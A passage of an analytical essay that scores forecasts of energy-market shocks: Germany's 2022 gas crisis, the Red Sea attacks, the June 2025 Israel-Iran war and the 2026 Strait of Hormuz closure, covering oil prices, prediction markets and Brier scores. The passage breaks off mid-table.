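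Imports made a much bigger difference. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its normal consumption but gained extra supplies from elsewhere equal to 33%. Some of this gas came by ship through Dutch and Belgian terminals, and some was available because other European countries had cut their own use. Germany replaced far more gas than Bachmann and colleagues had assumed it could, so the shortage was milder than in either side's main scenario.

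Government aid also helped, but the optimistic forecast had already assumed it. In 2023 Germany introduced a "gas price brake" that subsidised bills without making extra gas cheaper. If a household had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year before the crisis and its price rose to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the state paid the difference from a 12-cent reference price on 80% of past use, or €1,040. This reduced the household's bill from €2,500 to €1,460 if it used as much gas as before, and it still saved the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did without.

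Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, considers it crucial that policy preserve the incentive to save gas, because the forecast would have failed if the government had suppressed it. Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls be Optimal?*, argue that the government waited too long to act on prices. Gas use had already fallen sharply by the time the gas price brake took effect.

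### Wages and heavy industry

Krebs's main reply is that growth in 2022 is a poor measure of the damage, because Germany was still recovering from the pandemic and would have grown faster without the energy crisis. In *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, Krebs (2023) compared output over the year after the invasion with what five German research institutes had forecast in spring 2022. Output was 4.3% below the forecast, compared with shortfalls of 2.5% in the pandemic and 5.8% in the financial crisis.

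Krebs is right that the comparison should be with what would have happened otherwise. But the 4.3% includes every effect of the war, such as higher interest rates and uncertainty, as well as any errors in the institutes' forecast. Bachmann and colleagues estimated only the additional cost of losing Russian energy when prices were already high. Krebs also puts the crisis's cost at €100 billion, about 2.6% of a year's output. That is compatible with the 4.3% if the latter is the gap at the end of the year and the average gap was smaller.

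Output figures also leave out a loss of income. Germany's bill for imported energy rose from €70 billion in 2021 to €137 billion in 2022, which Krebs estimates cost the country about 2% of its national income. Wages rose more slowly than prices, and real wages fell by 4% in 2022, the largest fall since records began in 1950. They had recovered most of this loss by the end of 2024, after rising 3.1% that year. Workers fared worse in 2022 than the growth figures suggest, but the optimistic forecast had not ruled out that high energy prices would hurt them.

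It is harder to judge whether the crisis did lasting harm. Krebs and Weber calculate that at the start of 2024 output was 7% below its pre-pandemic trend and real wages were 10% below theirs. But that gap also reflects the pandemic, and German output had already stagnated between 2019 and the invasion.

German industry has done worse since the first year. Total industrial production fell by about 4.5% in 2024, and energy-intensive production had still not recovered by 2025. High energy costs probably weakened chemicals and other energy-intensive industries. They are a less convincing explanation for carmakers' troubles, since carmakers were also losing sales to Chinese competitors. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 counts strongly against forecasts that a gas shortage would halt all of industry, but a one-year forecast cannot show whether ammonia plants that closed during the crisis will reopen.

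## The Red Sea attacks of 2023-24 and the twelve-day war of June 2025

In late 2023 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. In June 2025 Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war that threatened the Strait of Hormuz. Neither crisis did much harm to the world economy. Many ships avoided the Red Sea, but inflation kept falling. The Strait of Hormuz never closed, so the war did not test forecasts of what a closure would cost.

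### The World Bank's scenarios

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel went to war in Gaza. Three weeks later, the World Bank's *Conflict in Middle East Could Bring 'Dual Shock' to Global Commodity Markets* (2023) gave three scenarios for a wider war, each based on a past disruption to oil supply.

| Scenario | Oil lost | Earlier example | Initial oil price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small disruption | 0.5 to 2 mb/d | Libya, 2011 | $93 to $102 |
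| Medium disruption | 3 to 5 mb/d | Iraq, 2003 | $109 to $121 |
| Large disruption | 6 to 8 mb/d | Arab embargo, 1973 | $140 to $157 |

The World Bank expected oil to average $90 a barrel in the last quarter of 2023 and $81 in 2024 if the war between Israel and Hamas did not spread. Brent averaged about $84 in that quarter and about $81 in 2024. The war did spread to the Red Sea and Lebanon, and Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in April and October 2024, but the forecast for 2024 was still accurate because the fighting took almost no oil off the market. None of the Bank's three scenarios for a supply disruption occurred, so the prices it forecast for them could not be tested.

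The scenarios were at least plausible. The Bank expected a loss of 6 to 8 mb/d, or 6% to 8% of world supply, to raise prices by 56% to 75%. This implies a price elasticity of demand of about 0.1, much closer to academic estimates than the 0.02 behind JPMorgan's $380 scenario for Russian oil. In April 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz removed even more oil, about 10.5 mb/d according to the Institute for Energy Research, and Brent briefly passed $126 (Axios, *Oil prices hit highest level since Iran war's start*, 2026).

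### Why shipping costs rose

The Bank's scenarios measured a wider war by how much oil it would remove from supply, but the Houthi attacks mainly disrupted container shipping. About 15% of the world's seaborne trade normally passes through the Suez Canal. According to the IMF's *Red Sea Attacks Disrupt Global Trade* (2024), the volume of trade through the canal fell by half in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier, while the volume going around the Cape of Good Hope rose by about 74%.

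The detour made each voyage about 30% longer, so a ship could make fewer voyages a year. J.P. Morgan estimated that this was equivalent to losing about 9% of the world's container shipping capacity. A rough calculation gives the same figure, since about 30% of container trade used the Suez Canal and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Container shipping rates rose far more than 9%. By late January 2024 they averaged two and a half to three times their early December level, and rates from Asia to Europe had risen nearly fivefold. Rates eased in the spring and then rose again. The consultancy Drewry's index of the average cost of shipping a 40-foot container rose from about $1,400 in late November 2023 to nearly $6,000 in July 2024, compared with a pandemic peak above $10,000.

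### Forecasts of inflation

Forecasters disagreed about how much of this cost would reach consumers.

| Forecaster | Assumption | Addition to world inflation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Freight rates as observed in early 2024 | 0.1 on core inflation in 2024 |
| J.P. Morgan | The jump in rates persists | 0.3 on core inflation in the first half of 2024 |
| OECD | Doubled rates persist | 0.4 on consumer prices after a year, in member countries |
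| IMF | Shipping costs rise 150% and oil 15% | 0.7 in 2024 and 0.25 in 2025 |

Goldman Sachs estimated that sea freight makes up only about 0.7% of what consumers pay for goods. If freight rates doubled and firms passed on a little over half of the added cost, goods prices would rise by about 0.4%. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would rise by about 0.1 points because services make up most of core spending (MNI). The OECD gave freight a much larger role, estimating that the same doubling would raise import prices by nearly 5%, according to NCB Capital Markets' *Red Sea Tensions Risk Significantly Higher Inflation*.

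These forecasts were conditional, and the institutions did not expect the worst of them to come true. The OECD's chief economist, Clare Lombardelli, said that a surge in inflation from shipping was not the most likely outcome, according to IndraStra Global's *OECD Warns of Higher Inflation Due to Red Sea Tensions* (2024). The Dutch bank ABN AMRO (2024) did not think a new surge was coming. Export Finance Australia's *Red Sea hostilities raise risk of inflationary trade bottlenecks* noted that shipyards were delivering many new container ships and that demand for goods was weak. J.P. Morgan said that most of the retailers it followed had locked in lower freight rates for at least the first half of the year.

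In April 2024 the IMF forecast world inflation of 5.9% for the year, according to Business Recorder's *Oil price spike threatens IMF global outlook* (2024), and it turned out to be about 5.8%. In the euro area, where more expensive shipping from Asia should have hurt most, annual inflation in goods other than food and energy fell from 2.5% in December 2023 to 0.7% in June 2024.

This is good evidence against a new inflation surge, but it cannot show whether Goldman Sachs or the OECD was more accurate, because goods inflation was already falling as pandemic supply problems ended and might have fallen slightly faster without the attacks. The larger estimates look doubtful, though. Container rates over 2024 averaged nearly three times their November 2023 level. Under the OECD's rule of thumb, that implies an effect of roughly 0.7 points, which should have been visible in European goods prices.

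Most container lines were still avoiding the canal well into 2025. Although the disruption was large and long, it did little damage, partly because ships had another route. Tankers leaving the Persian Gulf have no other sea route. Some Gulf oil can go by pipeline, but the Dallas Fed's *Energy Indicators* (2025) described the capacity to bypass the Strait of Hormuz as extremely limited.

### Oil prices during the twelve-day war

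Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on the night of 21 June. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz at the time.

| Date in June 2025 | Event | Brent, dollars per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Day before the first Israeli strikes | 69 |
| 19 June | Seventh day of the war | 79 |
| 20 June | Last trading day before the American strikes | 77 |
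| 23 June, highest price | Trading resumes after the American strikes | 81 |
| 23 June, close | Iran attacks an American base in Qatar | 71 |
| 24 June, close | Ceasefire | 67 |

The EIA's *Petroleum prices reacted to economic and geopolitical uncertainty in the second quarter* (2025) gives the prices for 12 and 19 June, and The Star's *Oil falls 6% as Israel-Iran ceasefire cuts Mideast supply risk* (2025) gives the closing price on the day of the ceasefire.

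On 23 June Brent had its steepest daily fall since August 2022, according to Gulf Daily News. Iran had retaliated against a military base and left tankers alone, which traders took as a sign that the conflict would not disrupt oil supplies. As in January 1991, oil fell on news of an attack because traders had feared something worse. The next day Brent closed below its pre-war price of $69 on 12 June. Traders had probably started to worry before the first strikes, so that price already reflected some fear.

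The Dallas Fed said rising output from OPEC and its partners and modest growth in demand kept Brent from going higher. Israel's strikes had also left Iran's export facilities standing.

### The odds of a closure

Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, could buy contracts that paid out if Iran halted or severely restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. One contract had a deadline of 30 June 2025, and another ran to the end of the year.

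Traders put the odds of Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz at 24% on 11 June, before the war, and at 47% three days later, according to MEXC (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange. CoinDesk's *The Probability of Iran Blocking Strait of Hormuz Surges to 52%* (2025) reported that the American strikes raised the odds for the whole year from 33% to 52% in a day, and the odds for June from 14% to 40%. The two contracts implied a 40% chance of a closure in the nine days left in June, but only a 20% chance in the following six months if Iran had not closed the strait by then (12 ÷ 60).

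JPMorgan was less worried, although in mid-June it raised its probability of the worst case, which included a blocked strait, from 7% to 17%, according to Wallstreetcn's *JP Morgan raises the "worst-case scenario probability" to 17%* (2025). After the ceasefire, Goldman Sachs calculated from option prices that the chance of a disruption in the strait was 4% (Anil, *Oil market reflects slim chance of supply disruption, Goldman analysts say*, 2025).

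The strait stayed open for the rest of 2025, so Polymarket's 52% has a Brier score of 0.27 and JPMorgan's 17% has a score of 0.03. But that outcome was only 1.7 times as likely under JPMorgan's figure as under Polymarket's, and JPMorgan's worst case was a narrower event. Goldman Sachs also warned that few people were trading the Polymarket contracts. But the contracts were large compared with the 2003 bets on Saddam Hussein, since 5,762 traders exchanged $7 million on the June contract alone, according to Struct's *Will Iran close the Strait of Hormuz before July*.

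Metaculus asked more precisely for the lowest number of oil tankers that would pass through the strait between 15 June and 1 September. The 31 forecasters' combined estimate was 25.9, and the answer was 27 (Metaculus' *What will be the lowest number of oil tankers*). They correctly expected traffic to continue, but their accuracy is less impressive if most of them settled on that estimate after the ceasefire, when past traffic was a good guide to the rest of the summer.

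### What banks expected a closure to cost

| Bank | Scenario in June 2025 | Brent |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | The strait closes, probably briefly | about $90 |
| Barclays | Worst-case regional war | above $100 |
| Goldman Sachs | Flows through the strait halve for a month, then stay 10% lower for 11 months | peak of $110 |
| Deutsche Bank | The strait closes and all Iranian supply stops | above $120 |
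| JPMorgan | Regional war that closes the strait | $120 to $130 |

investingLive gives the Barclays and JPMorgan figures, and the Deutsche Bank figure is from Fortune (2025). The banks differed partly because they imagined closures of different lengths. Citigroup's analysts thought that every effort would go into reopening the strait, so it would not stay shut for months, according to Energy Connects' *Oil Could Spike to $90 If Strait of Hormuz Shut, Citigroup Says* (2025). Goldman Sachs expected Brent to fall back to about $95 by the last quarter of 2025 even after its one-month disruption, as the Cyprus Mail's *Goldman Sachs warns of oil price surge on Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reported.

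### A correct forecast or good luck

On 19 June Brent cost $79, which was $12 more than after the ceasefire. If the whole $12 reflected the risk of a closure, the implied chance of one was $12 divided by the rise traders expected a closure to cause from the post-ceasefire price of $67. If they expected oil to reach $120, as the more pessimistic banks did, the chance was 12 ÷ 53, or 23%. If they expected $90, as Citigroup did, it was 12 ÷ 23, or 52%, the same as Polymarket's peak. The price is therefore consistent with traders thinking a closure was unlikely but would be very costly, or that it was about as likely as not but would be mild. Both chances are too high if some of the $12 reflected the risk of losing only Iran's own exports.

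The strait stayed open, but that does not settle the matter either. It would stay open 95% of the time if the true chance of a closure was 5%, and 60% of the time if it was 40%. In both cases the oil price would rise with the fighting and fall after the ceasefire. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about 1.6 to one.

The reasons investors gave at the time are better evidence. Edwards (2025) reported in *Trump's threat of 'regime change' in Iran is being greeted with calm* that investors thought closing the Strait of Hormuz would hurt Iran most, because Iran depended on oil revenue and sold most of its oil to China, a friendly country. Iran had also threatened to close the strait many times and had never done it. The argument was sensible in a limited war, and Iran's choice of target in Qatar fits it.

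But the argument assumes that Iran's leaders expected to stay in power. A government that fears it is about to fall has much less reason to protect next year's oil revenue. President Trump raised the possibility of regime change during the war, and the price of oil fell back that morning. Investors were judging how Iran's leaders saw their own interests, and that kind of judgement had misled some forecasters about Russia in January 2022. Investors were right in June 2025, but a longer war could easily have changed the leaders' calculation.

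### The lesson investors drew

By the end of June, Goldman Sachs was attributing the rapid fall in oil prices partly to traders' recent experience of geopolitical shocks that had not seriously disrupted supply. In September 2019, for example, an attack on Saudi oil facilities raised Brent by about 15% in a day, but the increase disappeared within about two weeks. Prices also settled after Israel and Iran exchanged fire in 2024. That October, the World Bank's *Global Commodity Prices Set to Fall Through 2026 Amid Historic Oil Glut* (2024) predicted that a large oil surplus would probably limit the effect of even a wider Middle East war on prices.

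A run of crises that fade is weaker evidence that the next one will fade than it seems. If each crisis had a 10% chance of closing the strait, five in a row would pass safely 59% of the time, and ten in a row 35% of the time. Each calm outcome also makes traders less willing to pay for protection in the next crisis, so a small price rise can reflect their memory of earlier crises more than new information about the current one. Investors in July 1914 had also seen several recent crises pass without a war between the great powers.

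On 23 June 2025 the brokerage Wedbush told clients that investors would see the threat from Iran as gone. When American forces gathered in the Middle East again in early 2026, a commentator wrote that markets would largely ignore an attack, as they had the year before. After the war began, the same commentator repeated the point under the headline "The Iran War Doesn't Matter to Global Investors".

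Within weeks the same commentator published a correction, Leading Thoughts' *Getting It Wrong*. The original forecast had assumed that any interruption to oil shipments would be brief, because the American navy would destroy Iran's and keep the strait open. The commentator now thought this ignored the advantages of defenders and the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones had frustrated a much larger military. The new forecast was that energy prices would stay high for longer and a recession was more likely, because investors would have to allow for another closure even if the fighting stopped at once.

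In a candid correction, the commentator noted that the S&P 500 was still only slightly below its prewar level. One reader suggested that the apology might have come too soon, and had a point about shares. In late April Advisor Perspectives (2026) still argued that the war was no serious threat to American shares, and noted that they had begun to slip a month before it started because of fears about artificial intelligence. By early June world shares had risen 17.1% from their March low to record highs, according to The National's *The Iran war is no reason to flee stocks* (2026). But the strait, which the commentator had expected to reopen quickly, was still shut.

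## The Strait of Hormuz, 2026: was the closure foreseen, and its length?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and within days Iran had almost entirely closed the Strait of Hormuz. Traders on prediction markets had thought an American attack likely in 2026, but gave low odds to one that week. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had given a severe disruption of the strait a 5% chance. Once the strait closed, most forecasters expected it to reopen sooner than it did.

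### From closure to partial recovery

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran, and Iranian forces warn ships by radio not to pass |
| 2 March | Iran confirms that it has closed the strait |
| 8 April | The United States and Iran agree a ceasefire |
| 13 April | Talks fail, and the American navy blockades Iranian ports |
| 17 June | The two presidents sign an interim deal, and the blockade ends the next day |
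| 8 July | The truce collapses after Iran strikes ships in the strait |
| 14 July | The American navy restores the blockade |
| 17 August | The deal expires |
| October | Attacks on ships reach their highest weekly number of the war, but oil exports recover |
| 1 December | Tankers are still striking mines |

The Associated Press reported the June deal in *White House postpones sending Vance to Switzerland for talks with Iran negotiators* (2026) and the return of the blockade in *U.S. military restores blockade in response to Iran's attacks on ships* (2026).

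Scattered attacks by drones, missiles and small boats were enough to close the strait. Insurers withdrew cover in the first week, and most shipowners would not sail without it. The strait carried 1.9 mb/d of crude in March, down from 16.1 mb/d before the war, according to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026).

The same study measures the length of the closure by adding up the share of normal oil traffic lost over time, so a month at half the usual volume counts as half a month of closure. By this measure, the traffic lost in the five and a half months to 15 August equalled 4.2 months of full closure. The figure for all Gulf exports is 2.7 months, because pipelines carried some oil around the strait.

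The recovery came without a new peace deal. Gulf oil exports were above 80% of their prewar level in November, Pan (2026) reported for Reuters. Pan also reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said five tankers had struck mines in about two days.

### Before the war

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that on 21 February, Polymarket prices implied a 20% chance of an American strike on Iran by 28 February, a 63% chance by the end of March and a 75% chance by the end of the year. Traders therefore saw a 27% chance (20% divided by 75%) that a strike, if it came in 2026, would come within the week.

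Fan and colleagues found the same pattern across Polymarket's contracts on conflicts. Only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would. A day before the news broke, prices predicted 56% of 208 unscheduled events, compared with all 51 central bank decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance. The study also cites reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million in the hours before the strike on Iran, mostly on the 28 February contract, so a few traders may have known the date.

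Forecasts of a closure are harder to find. In autumn 2025, 60 Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance that the strait would close before the end of that year (ADQ, 2025, *Will the Strait of Hormuz be closed before 2026?*). The clearest forecast for 2026 is on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. On 2 January it opened *In 2026, will tanker ship daily transit calls* (2026), a question on whether fewer than 15 tankers a day would pass on two consecutive days. Until then, the lowest daily count had been 26.

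The crowd's estimate rose from about 21% to 56% over a month that ended by mid-March. The 21% therefore dates from before the war, but the 56% could date from before or after it began.

On 27 February, the day before the attack, Oxford Economics' *Iran and the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) set out four scenarios: the strait would stay open without much disruption (45%), tensions would ease (20%), low-level attacks would halve traffic for two months (30%), or Iran would stop all traffic for up to a week (5%). Excluding the scenario in which tensions eased, the chance of a complete halt was still only about 6% (5 ÷ 80). No scenario included a halt of more than a week.

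| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-February | Good Judgment Open | Fewer than 15 tankers a day, two days running | 21% | 0.62 |
| By 20 February | Good Judgment Open | Iran strikes a Gulf Arab state | 59% | 0.17 |
| 21 February | Polymarket | American strike by 28 February | 20% | 0.64 |
| 21 February | Polymarket | American strike by 31 March | 63% | 0.14 |
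| 27 February | Oxford Economics | Iran halts traffic | 5% | 0.90 |

Oil prices also implied a fairly low chance of closure. Oxford Economics estimated that fear of conflict was adding about $9 to the price of oil, which was then about $70 and would otherwise have been about $61. Bloomberg Economics thought that a complete closure would raise Brent to $108, according to the economics blog Econbrowser's *Closing the Strait of Hormuz?* (2026). If the whole $9 reflected the risk of a closure, the implied probability was 9 ÷ (108 − 61), or 19%, which has a Brier score of 0.66. This probability is probably too high, like the similar estimate for June 2025.

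Insurers raised the price of covering one passage from 0.125% of a ship's insured value to between 0.2% and 0.4% just before the war. By late July they were charging 7.5% to 10%, according to Lloyd’s List Intelligence's *Strait of Hormuz Brief* (2026).

### Why a closure seemed unlikely

Oxford Economics thought that Iran would struggle to close the strait against a rapid international response, and would find it even harder to keep it closed. Many analysts also thought, as investors had in June 2025, that Iran would not want to block its own trade.

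That argument depended on a closure stopping everyone's ships. Iran instead attacked other countries' ships and let its own through. In the week of 16 to 22 March, vessels linked to Iran made 97% of all transits, according to a Lloyd's List column republished as Infomarine's *The Daily View*.

The American blockade in April took away this advantage. By August, Iran was exporting about 0.3 mb/d of oil, down from 1.7 mb/d in 2025, but it would still not reopen the strait on American terms. The analysts had probably overestimated how much oil revenue would matter to a government fighting for survival, whose supreme leader had died in the first strikes.

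Some people foresaw the closure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, warned President Trump before the attack that Iran might close the strait. Trump expected Iran to give in before closing it, and believed that American forces could reopen it if necessary.

### What counted as closed

Polymarket's contract on a closure originally paid out if Iran halted or "severely" restricted shipping, without defining "severely". On 1 March, the day after the war began, Polymarket added a definition. The seven-day average of ships passing had to be at least 80% lower than 30 days earlier, and Iran's actions had to be the direct cause. A consensus of credible reports that Iran had halted traffic would also count.

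Adler, who leads the question-writing team at Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, criticised Polymarket in *Let Me Get This Strait* (2026) for writing the rules after the game had started. Adler also pointed out that insurers had started cancelling policies soon after the first bombs fell, so it was unclear whether Iran had "directly" caused the fall in traffic.

The seven-day average also made the test slow to respond. If 75 ships a day normally pass and traffic stops overnight, the average is still 21 after five days, a fall of 71%. The fall exceeds 80% only on the sixth day. A five-day halt would have been unprecedented in the strait's modern history, but it would not have met the numerical test.

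On 5 March, traders put the chance of a closure by 31 March at 82%. Ships had almost stopped passing by then, so much of the remaining 18% was probably doubt about the contract's rules or about whether the halt would last a few more days. Orrery's *Will Iran close the Strait of Hormuz by March 31?* records that the contract paid out, which gives the 82% forecast a Brier score of 0.03. According to Struct, 12,821 traders exchanged $83 million on this contract, about twelve times as much as on the June 2025 contract.

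### Forecasts of reopening

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Polymarket | Strait open at the end of April | 37% | No | 0.14 |
| Mid-May | Polymarket | Normal traffic by 30 June | 32.5% | No | 0.11 |
| Mid-June | Metaculus | Normal traffic on any day before September | 68% | Yes | 0.10 |
| About 21 June | Polymarket | Normal traffic by 31 July | 41.5% | No | 0.17 |
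| Late June | Sentinel | Over half of prewar traffic on 15 July | 43% | No | 0.18 |
| Late June | Sentinel | Over half of prewar traffic on 15 October | 71% | Almost certainly not | 0.50 |
| 30 July | Polymarket | Normal traffic by 31 August | 8% | No | 0.01 |
| 17 August | Kalshi | Strait reopens by the start of October | 8% | No | 0.01 |

The first forecast comes from Econbrowser's *Probability of 2 Qtr Negative Growth in 2026 at Post-Strike High* and the last from a later Econbrowser post. Kalshi is an American prediction market. The Polymarket prices for May and June come from less reliable sources, ScrollNews and Blockchain News' *Iran, US clash on Hormuz status*.

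The deal of 17 June was the best chance of reopening the strait. While it was in force, the seven-day average peaked at about 27 ships a day, compared with 75 in 2025, according to Universal Asset Owners' *A signed deal reopened Hormuz to 27 ships a day* (2026), a newsletter for investors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery*, published on the day the truce collapsed, listed obstacles that would have remained even if the deal had survived, including transit fees, mines and damaged infrastructure.

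On 24 June, more than 60 ships passed through the strait, the most in one day since the war began. This encouraged the forecasters at Sentinel, which publishes weekly estimates of global risks (*US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire*, 2026). Iran then fired on a ship using the route along Oman's coast, and traffic fell again.

Sentinel's question required a seven-day average above 52 ships, so one busy day did not satisfy it. Metaculus' *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* required normal traffic on only one day and had resolved Yes by 11 July, probably because of a day like 24 June. A reader who saw only that result could wrongly conclude that the strait had reopened.

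The odds of reopening also moved sharply with the news. In late July, Kalshi's price for normal traffic by July 2027 fell from nearly 70% to 47% in two days. The chance of normal traffic by the end of 2026 was 52% on 8 July and 33% on 17 August.

Universal Asset Owners was far more pessimistic, and in August it put the chance of normal traffic in 2026 at 5%. It compared the closure with earlier disruptions, especially the Red Sea, where traffic through the Suez Canal was still about 45% below its 2023 level after 32 months. It also simulated the crisis, with a 4% chance each week that fighting would give way to a truce and a 33% chance each week that a truce would collapse. Both figures came from the single truce in June, and the chance of a truce becoming a lasting settlement was a guess. With different assumptions, the chance of normal traffic by the end of 2027 ranged from 13% to 50%.

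If traffic does not return to normal by the end of December, that will be weak evidence about which method was better, because the outcome is only 1.4 times as likely under the forecast of a 5% chance of a return as under Kalshi's 33%.

### Counting ships and counting barrels

Forecasters did not agree on what normal traffic was. The contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket relied on PortWatch, an IMF service that counts ships from their tracking signals and recorded an average of 75 a day in 2025. Argus Media put the prewar level at about 135 a day, and Sentinel's threshold implies about 104. The 60 ships a day that prediction markets used as the threshold for normal traffic was 80% of PortWatch's 2025 average but only about 44% of Argus's prewar level.

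The war made counting even harder, because many captains turned off their transponders. Lloyd's List Intelligence estimated in late July that 70% of traffic could not be traced by transponder. It counted 73 transits between 10 and 16 August, while PortWatch recorded 25. Both counts were far below normal, so the difference did not change any of the outcomes above. But PortWatch's count would rise if captains turned their transponders back on, even if no more ships were passing.

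By October the number of ships was also a poor guide to the amount of oil. UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British naval office that warns merchant ships, put traffic in the middle of the month about 70% below its prewar level. But Kpler, a firm that tracks cargoes, estimated that the strait was carrying about 14 million barrels of oil a day, or 82% of the prewar amount.

One reason is that a small group of tankers made repeated trips through the strait and transferred their oil to other ships outside it. Lloyd's List Intelligence had described this shuttle trade in August. Forecasts that few ships would pass in October and that most of the oil would flow were therefore both correct. Universal Asset Owners had warned that ship traffic and oil flow might diverge, but acknowledged that its simulation did not allow for shipowners adapting without a peace deal.

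### The futures curve

The IMF based its April forecast on the March futures curve, which suggested a short disruption. But in late March, the Brent futures price for April was about what Econbrowser expected under a near-complete closure.

The April ceasefire lowered the oil price, but a reader commenting on Econbrowser's *Prediction Markets on Trump Credibility Re* (2026) noted that contracts for December 2026 stayed close to their March high. Traders apparently did not expect the ceasefire to end the disruption completely by December.

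They were right about that, and the futures curve in May was a fairly good forecast of the price. Contracts for delivery six to twelve months later traded between $80 and $95. Brent passed $100 again in October and cost $95.50 on 2 December, at or slightly above the top of that range and about $25 above its prewar level.

The curve was a worse guide to when the strait would reopen. Some oil reached buyers by other routes, so traders could be nearly right about the price even if they were wrong about the reopening.

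### Which way the errors ran

Seven of the eight reopening forecasts in the table were for events that did not happen. Their average probability was 34%, so two or three of the seven events should have happened if the forecasts were well calibrated. If the forecasts had also been independent, the chance of none happening would have been only about 3%. But the collapse of one truce in July settled most of them, so they amount to far fewer than seven independent tests. Their average Brier score of 0.16 is also better than answering 50% every time.

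Direct estimates of the closure's length are stronger evidence that forecasters were too optimistic. Oxford Economics' worst scenario was a one-week halt. The IMF's assumptions in April and July were both too optimistic. In early June, 24 forecasters on Metaculus estimated that traffic would return to normal around 12 October, but it was still far below its prewar level then.

Earlier research gave mixed guidance on how long the closure would last. The US Energy Information Administration had found that oil outages caused by accidents usually end within weeks, while those caused by political conflict often last for years. But in 2018, experts surveyed for the US Department of Energy thought that a large disruption at a shipping chokepoint was equally likely to be short or long, and would never be very long. Universal Asset Owners, which cites both, argues that the Red Sea disruption has already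 proved the experts wrong.

The pessimists also made mistakes, at least about oil. In August, Universal Asset Owners thought the most likely outcome was that the strait would stay effectively closed through 2027. Two months later it was carrying about four-fifths of its usual oil, though the forecast may still prove right if judged by the number of ships passing through.

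## The Strait of Hormuz, 2026: what a closure was expected to cost, and what it cost

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz lasted longer than most forecasters expected, but it has so far damaged the world economy less than many of them thought a long closure would. Some analysts predicted oil at $200 a barrel, but Brent futures peaked at $126. In October the IMF still expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026. How much credit the calmer forecasters deserve depends on how much oil the world lost and how much of the damage was hidden by a boom in artificial intelligence (AI) investment.

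### How much oil the world lost

The disruption has lasted nine months, but the oil lost up to mid-August equalled only 2.7 months of Gulf oil exports. The closure therefore tested different forecasts depending on whether one measures it by time or by lost oil.

Gulf crude exports then recovered to 13.9 mb/d in September, more than 75% of the prewar amount, but exports of refined fuels such as diesel were still below half of theirs, according to IEA figures in EconoTimes' *Brent Trades Near Five-Month High as Gulf Refined-Product Shipments Lag* (2026). If exports were about 25% below the prewar amount from mid-August to the end of November, the total loss comes to about 3.6 months of exports, slightly more than a complete closure lasting one quarter would cause, but spread over three quarters.

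### Which price of oil

| Date in 2026 | Type of oil price | Dollars per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Brent futures | about 70 |
| 7 April | Physical Brent | 144 |
| 13 April | Physical Forties, a North Sea crude | 149 |
| 13 April | Brent futures | just over 100 |
| 30 April | Brent futures, highest of the year | 126 |
| 14 July | Brent futures | 86 |
| 9 September | Brent futures | 101 |
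| 9 September | Physical Brent | 114 |
| 30 October | Brent futures | 118 |
| 2 December | Brent futures | 95 |

Physical cargoes became far more expensive than futures contracts. In April the most quoted Brent contract was for June delivery, as the EIA explains, so a refinery that needed oil within weeks had to buy a physical cargo. Physical Brent reached a record on 7 April, according to S&P Global's *Atlantic physical crude dynamics following Dated Brent’s all-time high* (2026). On 13 April, Forties crude cost almost $50 more than Brent futures, as BNN Bloomberg's *Physical oil hits fresh record high* (2026) reported. Argus Media's *Crude futures surge 7pc to new four-year high* (2026) reports the futures peak.

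October may have been worse than April for buyers of physical oil. *Physical Brent hits record* (Mark, 2026) cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that physical Brent set a new record in October and at times cost over $50 more than futures.

Neither price includes delivery. By October, hiring a large tanker to take crude from the United States to Asia cost up to $77 million, compared with less than $10 million a year earlier (McDonnell, 2026, *Rates for oil tankers hit record high*). Such a ship carries about 2 million barrels, so freight rose from under $5 to as much as $38 a barrel. An Asian refinery could therefore pay $130 or more for American oil when futures cost about $105. Forecasts of $150 were roughly right for some cargoes, but forecasts of $200 were too high by any of these measures.

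The banks' June 2025 estimates can also be checked, since oil cost about as much then as it did just before the 2026 war. Deutsche Bank's and JPMorgan's estimates of $120 or more were close to the peak in futures, while Citigroup's $90 for a short closure was too low. Goldman Sachs's $110 was for a much milder disruption than the one that occurred.

### Why estimates ranged from $125 to $200

Robin Brooks estimated on 19 March that oil would rise by at most 80%, to about $125 a barrel. Brooks assumed that the Gulf would export half its usual amount, a loss of 10 million barrels a day, and that the price elasticity of demand was about 0.15. In June Brooks wrote that the case for $200 oil had never really existed.

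At that elasticity, the price has to rise 6.7% (1 ÷ 0.15) to cut consumption by 1%. The world used about 100 mb/d before the war, so a loss of 10 mb/d is 10% of supply. Cutting consumption by that much takes a price rise of ten times 6.7%, or 67%, from $70 to $117.

This linear approximation understates large changes. If the elasticity stays at 0.15 as the price climbs, each step is 6.7% of a price that has already risen, and the steps compound:

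new price ÷ old price = (1 − loss)^(−1/0.15)

A 10% loss multiplies the price by 0.9^(−6.67), or 2.02, raising it to $141. A 20% loss, which would result from a complete closure with no replacement, more than quadruples the price.

| Net loss of world supply | Price by linear approximation | Price at a constant elasticity of 0.15 |
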